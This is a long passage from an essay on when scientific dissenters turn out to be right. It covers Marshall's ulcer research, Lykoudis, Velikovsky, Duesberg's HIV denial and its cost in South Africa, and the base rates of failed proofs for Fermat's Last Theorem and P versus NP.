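The study took place between April and June 1982 and covered 100 patients already scheduled for endoscopy. The doctors took two samples from each, one for Warren's microscope and one for culture. Separate departments recorded the patients' answers to a questionnaire, the endoscopy findings and the microbiology. Nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. The bacteria were strongly associated with gastritis. Marshall noticed only later that all 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer carried them, as did about 80 per cent of those with a stomach ulcer.

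Chance is unlikely to explain why all 13 carried the bacteria. If two thirds of all the patients had carried them, and carrying them were unrelated to having an ulcer, the probability that all 13 would carry them is (2/3)¹³, or about 1 in 200. But the ulcers might have come first, from some other cause, and the bacteria might then have settled in the damaged tissue. Marshall and Warren acknowledged in their 1984 paper in The Lancet that a study of this kind couldn't prove cause and effect. They wrote that they believed the bacteria were a cause of gastritis and "probably" of ulcers as well.

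They could test this by giving the bacteria to someone healthy or by removing them from someone ill. Marshall had already failed to infect piglets. In 1984 he had an endoscopy, which found no bacteria in his stomach, and then swallowed about a billion of them. He was well for five days, then developed bad breath, nausea and vomiting. On the tenth day, a sample from his stomach showed severe gastritis and many of the bacteria. Accounts differ on whether his symptoms had already gone when he took an antibiotic about four days later.

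Marshall never had an ulcer, so the headline of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, is wrong. His experiment showed that the bacteria could cause gastritis in one previously uninfected man. In the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, the gastroenterologist J. Thomas Lamont calls the experiment the turning point, but Berche says that it did nothing to soften gastroenterologists' opposition. Berche's view fits the dates better, since general acceptance took another ten years.

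Between April 1985 and August 1987, Marshall and eight colleagues enrolled 100 patients with both a duodenal ulcer and the bacteria in a treatment trial. They randomly assigned each patient to cimetidine, which reduces stomach acid, or to a compound of the metal bismuth, which kills the bacteria. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. The trial was double-blind in that neither the patients nor the doctors managing them knew the laboratory findings. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. Tinidazole failed without bismuth because the bacteria quickly became resistant to it. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of the patients in whom the researchers could no longer detect the bacteria, and in 61 per cent of the others.

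The trial, published in The Lancet in 1988, was far better evidence than the 1982 study, but randomisation determined only which drugs patients took, not which patients got rid of the bacteria. Many of those who did had taken bismuth, which might have helped their ulcers in some other way. Trials with other drugs could answer that objection. Berche credits the final proof to a 1993 controlled trial in the New England Journal of Medicine, which combined two antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug instead of bismuth.

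### How acceptance came

Microbiologists were the first to take the idea seriously. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia declined to let Marshall present his results at its annual meeting. He presented them that year at a workshop on *Campylobacter* in Brussels, where they interested researchers from several countries. Some went home and found the bacteria in their own patients. The Lancet published letters from Warren and Marshall in June 1983 and their full paper a year later. According to an accompanying editorial, the work would be "very important indeed" if the hypothesis proved correct.

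By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on the subject. In the early 1990s, according to Thagard, conference discussions moved from whether the bacteria caused ulcers to how they did it and how to get rid of them. In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel of 14 experts, none of them associated with either side, to settle the matter. The panel heard 22 speakers, including some sceptics, and concluded that ulcer patients who carry the bacteria need antibiotics.

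Many doctors took longer. Thagard reports that in 1996 many still treated ulcers with acid-reducing drugs instead of antibiotics, and that some patients had to tell their doctors about the new treatment. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, writes that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics. The literature also changed gradually. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* counted how often articles mentioned ulcers together with each proposed cause, and found that infection overtook stress only in 2001. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. A few researchers still disagree, as in *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*.

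### Was Marshall ostracised?

Atwood argued in a 2004 essay for Skeptical Inquirer that the popular story, in which the medical elite ostracized Marshall and refused to listen to him, is largely a myth, and that the delay in accepting his theory was simply the time it took to run the trials. Marshall has encouraged the story himself. He told Upworthy Science, in *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers*, that to gastroenterologists the idea of a germ causing ulcers was "like saying the Earth is flat".

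Much of the record supports Atwood. Marshall's superiors suggested the project, and gastroenterologists at his hospital supplied the samples. When he moved to Fremantle Hospital, the staff there encouraged him to continue. The 1984 paper received negative reviews, but The Lancet's editor wanted to publish it and looked for reviewers who would agree with him. It appeared five months after Marshall submitted it. Australia's national medical research council and two drug companies helped pay for the 1985–87 trial. The makers of the best-selling acid-reducing drugs stood to lose a lot of money, but Thagard found that they did not resist.

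Many gastroenterologists were sceptical, and they had reason to be. Thagard calls the evidence on ulcers "meager" in the mid-1980s. He adds that even gastroenterologists very interested in the idea disliked how aggressively its supporters promoted it before doing careful experiments. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot", and Marshall called the sceptics the "Acid Mafia".

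Atwood also points out that medicine was willing to accept new infectious causes. In the same period researchers traced Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS to bacteria or viruses. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those diseases were newly recognised, while ulcers already had an accepted explanation. By the 1980s there were also drugs that healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, though the ulcers could return when the patient stopped taking them.

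Atwood is right that Marshall was not ostracized. But the time the trials took does not fully explain the delay. Marshall's trial enrolled and treated its patients in under two and a half years, yet the panel met more than five years after he published the results. Government funding agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the work. Drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of cheap antibiotics that none of them owned, so many researchers used money from other projects. The field needed more trials, and it would probably have had them sooner if funders had been less doubtful. The trials also don't explain why so many doctors hadn't changed their prescriptions by 1996.

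### The trial Lykoudis asked for

On 21 August 1967 Lykoudis wrote to the Greek minister of health to propose a test of his pill, Elgaco. Eminent professors would treat 100 ulcer patients at a state hospital, 50 conventionally and 50 with Elgaco. He wrote that he could understand the authorities' refusal to approve the pill but not their refusal to test it, and that he would become a laughing stock if it failed. The authorities rejected his proposal.

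Steven Novella, the physician who wrote the open letter to cranks, doesn't blame them. In a comment that Gorski reprints in Science-Based Medicine, he writes that Lykoudis's behaviour was "indistinguishable from the myriad quacks and charlatans" of his day and ours. He asks whether Lykoudis ran controlled trials or tried to enlist a microbiologist, or just expected people to take his word. Lykoudis did ask for a trial, but that did not set him apart. Atwood compares him to Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor with an unorthodox cancer treatment, who relied on selected case reports, said he treated some patients free of charge and spent years pleading for a proper test.

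Novella's criticism is largely fair. With so many patients, Lykoudis could have recorded what happened to each one, or given every second patient the standard treatment for comparison. In a letter to The Lancet that Gorski quotes, Michael Phillips likens him to a retail trader who served individual patients when he should have been selling his idea wholesale to other doctors.

But Novella's verdict is about whether officials could have known that Lykoudis was right, and the minister only had to decide whether to allow a trial. A trial did not require endoscopy or culture. Gorski describes how doctors in the 1960s could have run one using barium X-rays before and after treatment, pain scores and a count of the patients who later needed surgery. He doubts that Lykoudis had enough preliminary data by today's standards, but he grants that a bacterial cause was not wildly implausible on its face.

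Atwood thinks that doctors should normally identify an organism before they treat it with drugs. Antibiotics have side effects, different bacteria respond to different ones, and mistaken theories of infection have done great harm. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists who blamed insanity on bacteria removed their patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons. He adds that ulcers already had safer, effective treatments. That was true in 1984 but much less true in 1967, when the most reliable treatment was an operation. His warning about harm is also as much an argument for the trial as against it. Thousands of Greeks were already taking Elgaco, and if it was useless or dangerous, a trial on 100 patients could have protected the rest.

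Officials can't run a trial for everyone with a remedy and devoted patients, but Lykoudis's remedy consisted mostly of familiar drugs, the disease affected perhaps one person in ten, and he was willing to let his opponents treat the patients. Conduct might help separate sound dissenters from cranks, but the ministry could learn very little from his, so a trial was the only good way to find out whether the remedy worked.

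The result might still have been misleading. If Elgaco had cleared the bacteria from every patient and conventional treatment had cleared them from none, about 46 of the 50 patients on Elgaco would have recovered, against 30 or 31 of the others, assuming the healing rates Marshall later found. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But nobody has tested Elgaco, and Marshall's best combination cleared the bacteria from only about three quarters of patients. If Elgaco had cleared them from half, about 38 of its 50 patients would have recovered, too few to rule out chance. The professors could then have reported in good faith that Lykoudis was wrong about ulcers, even though his only mistake was about how well his pill worked.

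## Velikovsky and Duesberg, two dissenters who were wrong

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst, argued in 1950 that Venus had nearly collided with Earth in biblical times. Peter Duesberg, a leading virologist, argued from 1987 until his death in 2026 that HIV does not cause AIDS. Both were wrong, but their cases had features that admirers of dissent look for. Scientists pressured Velikovsky's publisher, and later discoveries matched two of his predictions. Duesberg was an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and his colleagues could not fully answer his objections at first.

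### A comet out of Jupiter

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had thrown out a huge comet, which swept past the Earth around 1500 BC. He said it interrupted the Earth's rotation, caused the disasters in the Book of Exodus and dropped the manna that fed the Israelites. Time's *Venus on the Loose* summarizes his claim that the comet later encountered Mars, settled into a regular orbit and became the planet Venus.

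Velikovsky had no training in astronomy, and Time noted that he took his evidence mostly from myths, from Greek to Polynesian. No myth describes an object nearly as big as the Earth almost hitting it. Stories of fire, flood and darkness are common, so an author who can choose from all the world's legends and adjust their dates will find some that fit almost any catastrophe. Scholars of the ancient world were as unimpressed as the astronomers. Nelson Glueck, the president of Hebrew Union College, told Time, "You can prove almost anything by the Bible."

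Astronomers heard about the book before it came out, and Harlow Shapley, the director of Harvard's observatory, wrote to the publisher, Macmillan, to protest. Macmillan sold many textbooks to universities, and some professors threatened to stop using them. The book became a bestseller, but within about two months Macmillan transferred it to Doubleday, which did not publish textbooks. Macmillan also dismissed the editor who had acquired it, and the Hayden Planetarium in New York dismissed Gordon Atwater, a curator who had recommended giving Velikovsky a fair hearing.

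In *The Velikovsky Affair*, a collection by Velikovsky's supporters, the political scientist Alfred de Grazia (1978) treats these events as a lesson in the freedoms that scientists allow or deny one another. The complaint of suppression was justified. The astronomer Carl Sagan, Velikovsky's best-known critic, later called the attempt the worst part of the affair.

But the boycott, like Galileo's trial, had no bearing on whether the theory was true. The astronomers were angry because a respected textbook publisher was selling, as science, a book that contradicted elementary mechanics. Velikovsky's supporters could have used the Galileo gambit without the boycott, but the boycott also let them say that his critics had avoided the argument.

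### Two correct predictions

On 14 October 1953 Velikovsky suggested in a lecture at Princeton that Jupiter probably gives off radio noise. The radio astronomers Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin detected this noise by accident in 1955. He had also written in his book that Venus must still be hot, when many astronomers imagined its climate was more like the Earth's. Radio measurements later put the temperature of Venus at almost 600 degrees.

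In December 1962, Science published *On Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*, a letter in which the Princeton physicist Valentine Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz asked their colleagues to recognise that Velikovsky had been the first to predict both discoveries. They disagreed with his theories but thought that, given these successes, scientists should re-examine his other conclusions objectively. His supporters overstated what the letter said. An account in the Grazian Archive says it credited him with three predictions, the third being the reach of the Earth's magnetic field.

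Giving Velikovsky priority was fair, but his predictions were weak evidence for his theory, partly because they were vague. He gave no temperature for Venus and no frequency or strength for Jupiter's signals. The geophysicists who predicted magnetic stripes on the sea floor said how wide the stripes should be, which is much harder to get right by luck. Suppose each of Velikovsky's predictions was certain to come true if his theory was correct and had a 1 in 4 chance of coming true if it was false. The two successes would then multiply the odds on the theory by 16, raising odds of 1 to a million to only 1 to 62,500.

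That calculation also includes only the successes. Velikovsky expected Venus to be rich in petroleum gases, but its atmosphere is about 96 per cent carbon dioxide, and its clouds are mostly sulphuric acid. If someone makes 20 predictions that each have a 1 in 5 chance of being right by luck, the chance of at least two successes is 93 per cent, and supporters can publicise those successes and ignore the failures.

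The largest problem is that Velikovsky's predictions would be true whether or not his theory was. Jupiter's radio noise comes from electrons moving in its strong magnetic field. A Jupiter that had never ejected a comet would produce the same noise, so the likelihood ratio for that prediction is close to 1.

Venus is hot because its thick atmosphere lets sunlight in and traps heat. In 1940 the astronomer Rupert Wildt used this greenhouse effect to predict a surface hotter than boiling water. According to Morrison's *Carl Sagan*, Sagan's doctoral thesis included the first computed greenhouse model of Venus, in which carbon dioxide and water vapour raised the temperature by hundreds of degrees. Velikovsky's defenders replied in a 1981 letter to Physics Today that, according to a report in Science, carbon dioxide could account for only part of the heat. But other gases and the clouds trap heat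 too, and a gap in the greenhouse explanation would not have been evidence that Venus had been a comet.

Velikovsky's own explanation does not even produce a hot surface. Suppose Venus was molten 3,500 years ago and soon formed a solid crust. The heat escaping through each square metre would now be

heat flow = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × κ × t)

where k is how well rock conducts heat (about 3 watts per metre per degree), ΔT is how much hotter the interior is than the surface (say 1,500 degrees), κ is how fast temperature changes spread through rock (about a millionth of a square metre per second) and t is the time in seconds. The result is about 8 watts. Venus absorbs about 160 watts per square metre from sunlight, so the leftover heat would warm an airless Venus by only about three degrees. If it were losing its original heat much faster than that, it would give off far more energy than it receives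 from the Sun, and spacecraft have found that it does not.

### What Sagan calculated

Sagan argued against the book at a 1974 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 24 years after the book came out. He listed ten problems, which Velikovsky.info summarises. The first was how Jupiter could have ejected Venus. An object must leave Jupiter at about 60 kilometres a second to escape, which takes 1.8 billion joules per kilogram. Vaporising rock takes roughly 10 million joules per kilogram, so if even 1 per cent of the launch energy had become heat, Venus would have left as a cloud of gas. The launch would have needed as much energy as the Sun gives off in about nine months.

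Sagan's second objection, about the number of close encounters, was weaker. He was widely quoted as putting their probability between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²⁸. Kogan, a defender of Velikovsky, objected in Physics Today in 1980 that Sagan had calculated the chance of six impacts, whereas Velikovsky had described near misses. According to Kogan's corrected figures, a comet travelling between the orbits of Jupiter and Venus has a 1 in 100 chance per thousand years of coming within 10 Earth radii of Earth, and a 1 in 11 chance of coming within 30, half the distance to the Moon.

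In these figures, the chance of an encounter is proportional to the target's area, so tripling the distance makes the chance nine times as high. By the same rule, the chance of an impact, at 1 radius, is about 1 in 10,000. Six impacts would then have a combined chance of 1 in 10²⁴, but six passes within 30 radii would have a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million. Multiplying the chances is doubtful anyway, because after two bodies have met once, their orbits still cross at the place where they met.

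Kogan also objected to Sagan's calculation that Venus, if heated by a pass near the Sun, would have cooled to 79 kelvin by now. Velikovsky had named other sources of heat as well. In 1982 another letter writer in Physics Today agreed that Sagan's calculations were faulty, but he set out to treat the planet's cooling correctly and so supply the valid refutation that Velikovsky's supporters said nobody had produced.

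Velikovsky's defenders were right that Sagan had made mistakes, but those mistakes did not help their theory. There was still no possible source for the energy needed to launch Venus. Mars also could not easily have moved Venus from a comet's path into its present orbit, which is the most nearly circular of any planet's, because Venus has nearly eight times the mass of Mars. Sagan concluded, in a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977), that rescuing the theory required "special pleading" and "the vague invention of new physics".

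Velikovsky did invent new physics, but he also tried to give reasons for it. Velikovsky (1950) argued in a letter to The Spectator that the pressure of sunlight was far too weak to sweep a comet's tail around as fast as astronomers saw it move, so comets must defy the law of gravitation. The puzzle was real, and in 1951 the German astronomer Ludwig Biermann also argued that light was too weak to explain the motion of some comet tails. Biermann concluded that a stream of particles from the Sun, now called the solar wind, was pushing on them, which required no change to the law of gravitation.

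### Duesberg's case against HIV

Duesberg had the credentials Velikovsky lacked. Hehlmann (2026) writes in *Prof. Peter Duesberg*, an obituary for a medical journal, that Duesberg helped discover the first cancer genes in viruses in 1970 at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1986 and held a special research award from the National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 1992. He was already an insider when he questioned whether a retrovirus caused AIDS.

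In *Cancer Research*, Duesberg's *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987) argued that retroviruses are widespread in healthy animals and hardly ever make them ill. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, a history of the movement that grew from the paper, quotes its conclusion that the virus was "not sufficient to cause AIDS" and that there was no good evidence that it was necessary. Over the next few years Duesberg put forward several arguments:

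- HIV was active in so few of a patient's immune cells that it could not be destroying the immune system.
- Most viruses cause illness within weeks, before the body has made antibodies. AIDS appeared years after infection, when antibodies were already present.
- AIDS was a new name for old diseases. Doctors called a pneumonia AIDS if the patient had HIV and just pneumonia if not, so the link between HIV and AIDS was partly a matter of definition.
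- The people who got AIDS had other things in common. He blamed recreational drugs, the anti-HIV drug AZT and, in haemophiliacs, the foreign proteins in their treatment.

The first two were good questions in 1987. In an obituary reposted in adamfoxie's *Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers* (2026), the virologist David Sanders says Duesberg "correctly pointed out that we didn't fully understand how it caused disease". Researchers explained much of this in the mid-1990s, when they found that the virus multiplies throughout the long symptom-free period, producing at least hundreds of millions of new particles a day. The body replaces many of the immune cells it loses, but over the years it falls behind.

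Leading journals also published Duesberg's arguments. The Scientist's *PNAS Publication of AIDS Article Spurs Debate Over Peer Review* reports that the academy's journal published a longer version of his case in 1989, with 196 references.

Duesberg's argument from definition was his cleverest, because it cast doubt on any count of AIDS cases. Researchers could avoid this problem by ignoring the diagnosis and comparing deaths from all causes among otherwise similar people with and without HIV.

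### Haemophiliacs with and without the virus

Haemophiliacs made such a comparison possible. Their blood does not clot properly, so they need injections of a clotting factor, which manufacturers at the time extracted from donated blood. Some batches contained HIV between 1979 and 1986. In *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population*, Darby, Ewart and colleagues (1995) followed all 6,278 males on the national haemophilia register from 1977 to 1991, of whom 1,227 contracted HIV. A reliable test became available in 1985, and the researchers then compared patients with and without the virus, adjusting for age.

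| Years | Severe haemophilia, with HIV | Severe, tested negative | Moderate or mild, with HIV | Moderate or mild, tested negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 2.4 |
| 1987–88 | 41.3 | 9.3 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| 1989–90 | 56.8 | 9.9 | 63.0 | 4.6 |
| 1991–92 | 80.8 | 3.6 | 84.7 | 4.1 |

The figures are deaths per 1,000 patients a year. The 15.0 for uninfected patients in 1985–86 is based on only eight deaths. Before 1985 the rate was steady at 8 per 1,000 in severe haemophilia and 4 in the milder forms. Among patients without HIV, it stayed close to those levels afterwards. From 1985 to 1992, 403 patients with HIV died. Had they died at the same rates as uninfected patients, the number would have been 60, so Darby and colleagues attributed the other 343 deaths, or 85 per cent, to HIV.

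Clotting factor can't explain the extra deaths among haemophilia patients with HIV, although Duesberg could object that they had usually received more of it than patients without HIV. If it had killed them, the extra deaths should have been concentrated among patients with severe haemophilia, who received much more of it than the others. But HIV added 41.4 deaths per 1,000 a year in severe haemophilia and 42.1 in the milder forms. AZT can't explain the deaths either, because HIV was already adding 34 deaths per 1,000 a year by 1987–88, and treatment for HIV became widespread among these patients only in about 1989.

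Studies elsewhere had similar results. *Causes of death in Canadians with haemophilia 1980-1995* found that patients with HIV were 16.7 times as likely to die, while those without it died no more often than other Canadian men. Triemstra (1995) found a relative risk of 27.5, though based on only a small number of deaths. No other haemophilia-related risk factor made a difference after adjustment for HIV.

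In a reply in The New York Review of Books, Duesberg wrote that even a perfect correlation doesn't prove causation, since everybody who eats a tomato dies. The comparison fails because people who don't eat tomatoes die too, whereas most haemophiliacs without HIV went on living.

### Combination therapy

A determined sceptic could still suppose that the contaminated batches contained some other poison. Drugs aimed at the virus provided a different test. If HIV were harmless, blocking it should not help patients, and if the drugs themselves caused AIDS, as Duesberg said of AZT, adding more of them should do harm.

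In 1997 Scott Hammer and colleagues published a trial of 1,156 patients whose immune systems HIV had already badly damaged. All of them received two drugs of the same type as AZT, and half, chosen at random, also received indinavir, which blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce. Eleven per cent of the patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 per cent of those on three. Because the extra drug was assigned at random, the result does not depend on any assumption about how the patients had lived or what else was in their blood.

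The longer-term results were more striking. Researchers followed 16,534 people from about the time they caught HIV. Before combination therapy arrived in 1996, the infection added 40.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. By 2004–06 it added about 6. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other care also improved, but it fits the trial's result and is hard to explain if HIV is harmless.

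Duesberg was right that AZT was toxic, and it did disappointingly little on its own. Deaths among the British haemophiliacs kept rising after treatment became common. HIV quickly becomes resistant to a single drug, as ulcer bacteria did in Barry Marshall's patients, and the remedy in both cases was to combine drugs.

### An expert's mistake

By the late 1990s Duesberg's position was no longer reasonable, but he never gave it up. Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026) recalls his remark, "That virus is a pussycat." His expertise may have contributed to the mistake. He had spent 20 years studying animal retroviruses, nearly all of them harmless, and he expected the new one to behave like the others, which was a sensible starting point. But finding out whether HIV kills people also meant studying patients and death rates, where his knowledge of viral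 genes gave him no special advantage.

Duesberg's credentials did not set him apart from his opponents either. Howard Temin, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on retroviruses, was among the scientists who answered him in *Science* in 1988. A layperson impressed by Duesberg's membership of the National Academy of Sciences would have had to explain why far more specialists, equally distinguished, disagreed with him.

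Duesberg may have been closer to the truth about cancer. Scientific American's editors explained in *When Pariahs Have Good Ideas* why they were printing his theory that cancer begins with damage to whole chromosomes instead of single genes. They had no doubt that HIV causes AIDS, and they described the cancer theory as still on the fringe. They were right to judge the two claims separately, though by then his reputation made that harder.

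### The cost in South Africa

Velikovsky's error did little harm outside academia, but Duesberg's reached people who needed treatment. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* describes Christine Maggiore, an HIV-positive American activist who took no antiretroviral drugs while pregnant or breastfeeding and did not have her children tested. Her daughter died of HIV-related pneumonia in 2005.

The damage was far greater in South Africa, where about 5.5 million people had the virus. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and in 2000 convened an advisory panel that included Duesberg. His government restricted nevirapine, which helps stop mothers from passing on the virus, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. It also held up a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal province. The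 health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic. *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2005) describes how campaigners took the government to the constitutional court, which ruled in favour of a national programme for mothers.

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, tried to count the deaths. The researchers, all at Harvard, took the number of AIDS deaths each year and multiplied it by the gap between the share of patients who received treatment and the share who could have:

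| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated (per cent, at most) | Treatable (per cent) | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3 | 5 | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3 | 10 | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3 | 20 | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3 | 30 | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10 | 40 | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23 | 50 | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 deaths. The researchers assumed that treatment would have postponed them by an average of 6.7 years, so the loss comes to about 2.2 million years of life. For newborns, they assumed 60,000 infections a year, 47 per cent of which nevirapine could prevent. They calculated that wider use of the drug would have spared about 35,000 babies from infection, and that each of these babies lost 45 years of life. In *Study Cites Toll of AIDS Policy in South Africa*, published in The New York Times, Dugger reported the two figures together as 365,000 premature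 deaths.

The estimate depends heavily on how many patients could have been treated, which the researchers had to judge. They chose 50 per cent for 2005 because Botswana had reached 85 per cent and Namibia 71. With a ceiling of 40 per cent, the number of lives lost falls to 226,800, and with 70 per cent it rises to 503,300. The researchers call their choices conservative, and in some ways they are, since they left out the infections that treatment prevents by making patients less contagious. But they attribute the whole gap in treatment to policy. Botswana had fewer than 2 million people, and a country more than 20 times as large might have expanded treatment more slowly even under a willing government.

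Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, reached a similar number by another method, estimating that the government could have prevented 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. According to AIDSTruth, she used the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy, as her benchmark. This avoids comparing South Africa with a much smaller country, although the Western Cape was richer than most other provinces and could probably treat people more easily. The two estimates are close partly by coincidence, since they cover different years, but both make it likely that the policy caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

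Neither estimate measures how much of this was due to Duesberg. Mbeki also objected to the drugs' side effects, and he might have resisted the drugs even if he had never heard of Duesberg. But Duesberg was a Berkeley professor and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, so Mbeki could point to a prominent scientist who also rejected the consensus on AIDS.

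## How many dissenters turn out to be right

A few famous cases can't show how often dissenters are right, whether they were right, like Wegener and Marshall, or wrong, like Velikovsky and Duesberg. Finding the base rate, the share of all dissenting claims of a given kind that turn out to be true, requires counting failures as well as successes, and most failures go unrecorded. The best counts come from mathematics, where many people have attempted the same problem and others can check their work.

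In the nineteenth century, the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan collected hundreds of "paradoxers", people whose views on science or mathematics differed from general opinion. According to Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, he pointed out that some of them were mainstream figures. But collectors choose the cases that strike them, so a book of cranks is a poor guide to how often dissenters are right, as is a list of geniuses who were wrongly dismissed.

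### The prize for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 to have a proof, but nobody found it. On 27 June 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, with money left by Paul Wolfskehl in his will. More than 620 people claimed a proof within a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum*. The University of St Andrews' *27th June* puts the total number of attempts in the thousands. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, collected the prize in 1997.

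All of the first 620 proofs were wrong. If a share p of such proofs were correct, the chance that 620 independent attempts would all fail would be (1 − p)⁶²⁰, which is below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 0.5 per cent. The first year alone is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1 in 200 of these proofs were correct, and the later failures lower that limit further.

The figure is much weaker evidence about outsiders than it seems. Wiles's proof relied on mathematics that nobody had in 1908, so professionals probably had no chance then either. Ferdinand Lindemann, famous for a proof about π, published four attempts on Fermat's theorem between 1901 and 1909, all mistaken. The figure also counts only complete proofs, so it leaves out partial progress such as Arthur Wieferich's useful result of 1909, for which the prize fund paid him 100 marks.

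Fermat's theorem is true, so all the claimants had the right conclusion even though their proofs failed. Counting true conclusions would give them a success rate of 100 per cent.

### 116 answers to one question

P versus NP is the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a computer can easily check that a round trip visits every town on a map exactly once, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a trip on every map. Most specialists think that P and NP are different, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling the question.

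The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger, in *The P-versus-NP page*, listed 116 attempts up to September 2016 to settle whether P equals NP. The list had 43 entries in November 2008, when Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, advised his readers to ignore all such papers. It then grew by about nine a year. According to the reference article *P versus NP*, 61 of the 116 attempts concluded that P equals NP, 49 that it does not, and 6 something else, such as that the question cannot be decided. Whichever answer is right, at least 49 attempts reached a false conclusion.

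Woeginger knew of only one paper on his list that experts had checked thoroughly and accepted, and it does not answer the question. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart of the University of Guelph claimed to have turned the round-trip problem into a linear program of manageable size, which computers could solve quickly. His error led to the accepted paper, in which Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1988 that any linear program for the problem with the symmetry of Swart's must be exponentially large.

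The list counts claims, so the same person can appear more than once, and not everyone on it is an outsider. One author claimed in 2012 to have proved that P and NP differ, in 2015 that they are equal, and in 2016 that they differ. Swart had a university post, and another author worked at a Toyota research centre. Not all the authors were cranks. Frederic Gillet posted a fast method for a hard problem in October 2013, and a month later he added that it didn't work and explained why. In 2005 another author took ten days to rename his "algorithm" a "heuristic", which is a method that comes with no guarantee.

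About three quarters of the last 40 entries appeared on arXiv, the online archive where researchers post papers before journals review them. Its moderators reject submissions that do not look like research, but they do not check proofs. Counting their rejections would be a poor way to count failures, because a rejected paper could still be correct.

### Is it worth looking?

So few attempts succeed that specialists disagree about whether to read new ones. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich has published his reasons for refusing. *Debunking proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2009) argues that for most people in the field it isn't worth the time, especially once the arguments with authors begin. But Lipton (2014) writes in *In praise of pnp proofs* that he and his co-author have spent a good deal of time on such papers and think there are reasons to look at them.

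Some claims can be checked in minutes. The blogger at Computational Complexity describes a paper whose author said he might have proved that P and NP differ, because finding a round trip through every town is hard. The blogger replied that the whole argument applied equally to finding a route that uses every *road* exactly once, which computers do easily, so the argument had to be wrong. Scott Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, recommends the same kind of test and is fairly sure that it has refuted every attempt he has seen. He advises against judging a proof by its author's credentials, because mathematicians have made catastrophic mistakes that way.

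A quick dismissal can miss correct work, as it did with Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who specialised in radio engineering. In 1952 he published a solution to a problem in number theory that went back to Gauss. Mathematicians did not accept it for years, mainly because he had quoted a textbook passage that they knew to be wrong, although his proof never used it. Heegner died in 1965. In 1967 Harold Stark published the first solution that the field broadly accepted, and specialists then went back to Heegner's paper and found it essentially sound.

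### Trisectors and self-taught physicists

The American mathematician Underwood Dudley spent years collecting attempts to trisect any angle (divide it into three equal parts) with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists, so the success rate of these attempts will always be zero.

It is still easy to see how someone could believe in a trisection. A compass and ruler can halve any angle, and therefore quarter it. A quarter plus a quarter of that quarter, and so on, comes closer and closer to a third:

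1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + 1/1024 ≈ 0.33301

For an angle of 60 degrees, those five steps give 19.98 degrees instead of 20. No protractor would reveal the difference, so the method will appear to work even to a trisector who measures the drawing carefully. But these failures can't be used to judge claims in fields where experts could be mistaken, because a proof had already ruled out success.

Proofs of that kind are rare in physics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder sold advice to self-taught theorists. In a 2016 essay for Aeon, she described clients who had learned physics from popular accounts and mostly lacked the mathematics to develop their ideas. Many of their theories were too vague to be right or wrong, which makes them hard to count. Her clients had chosen to pay a physicist for criticism, so they were probably more open to correction than the average person who writes to a physics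 department.

### Auditing the vindicated

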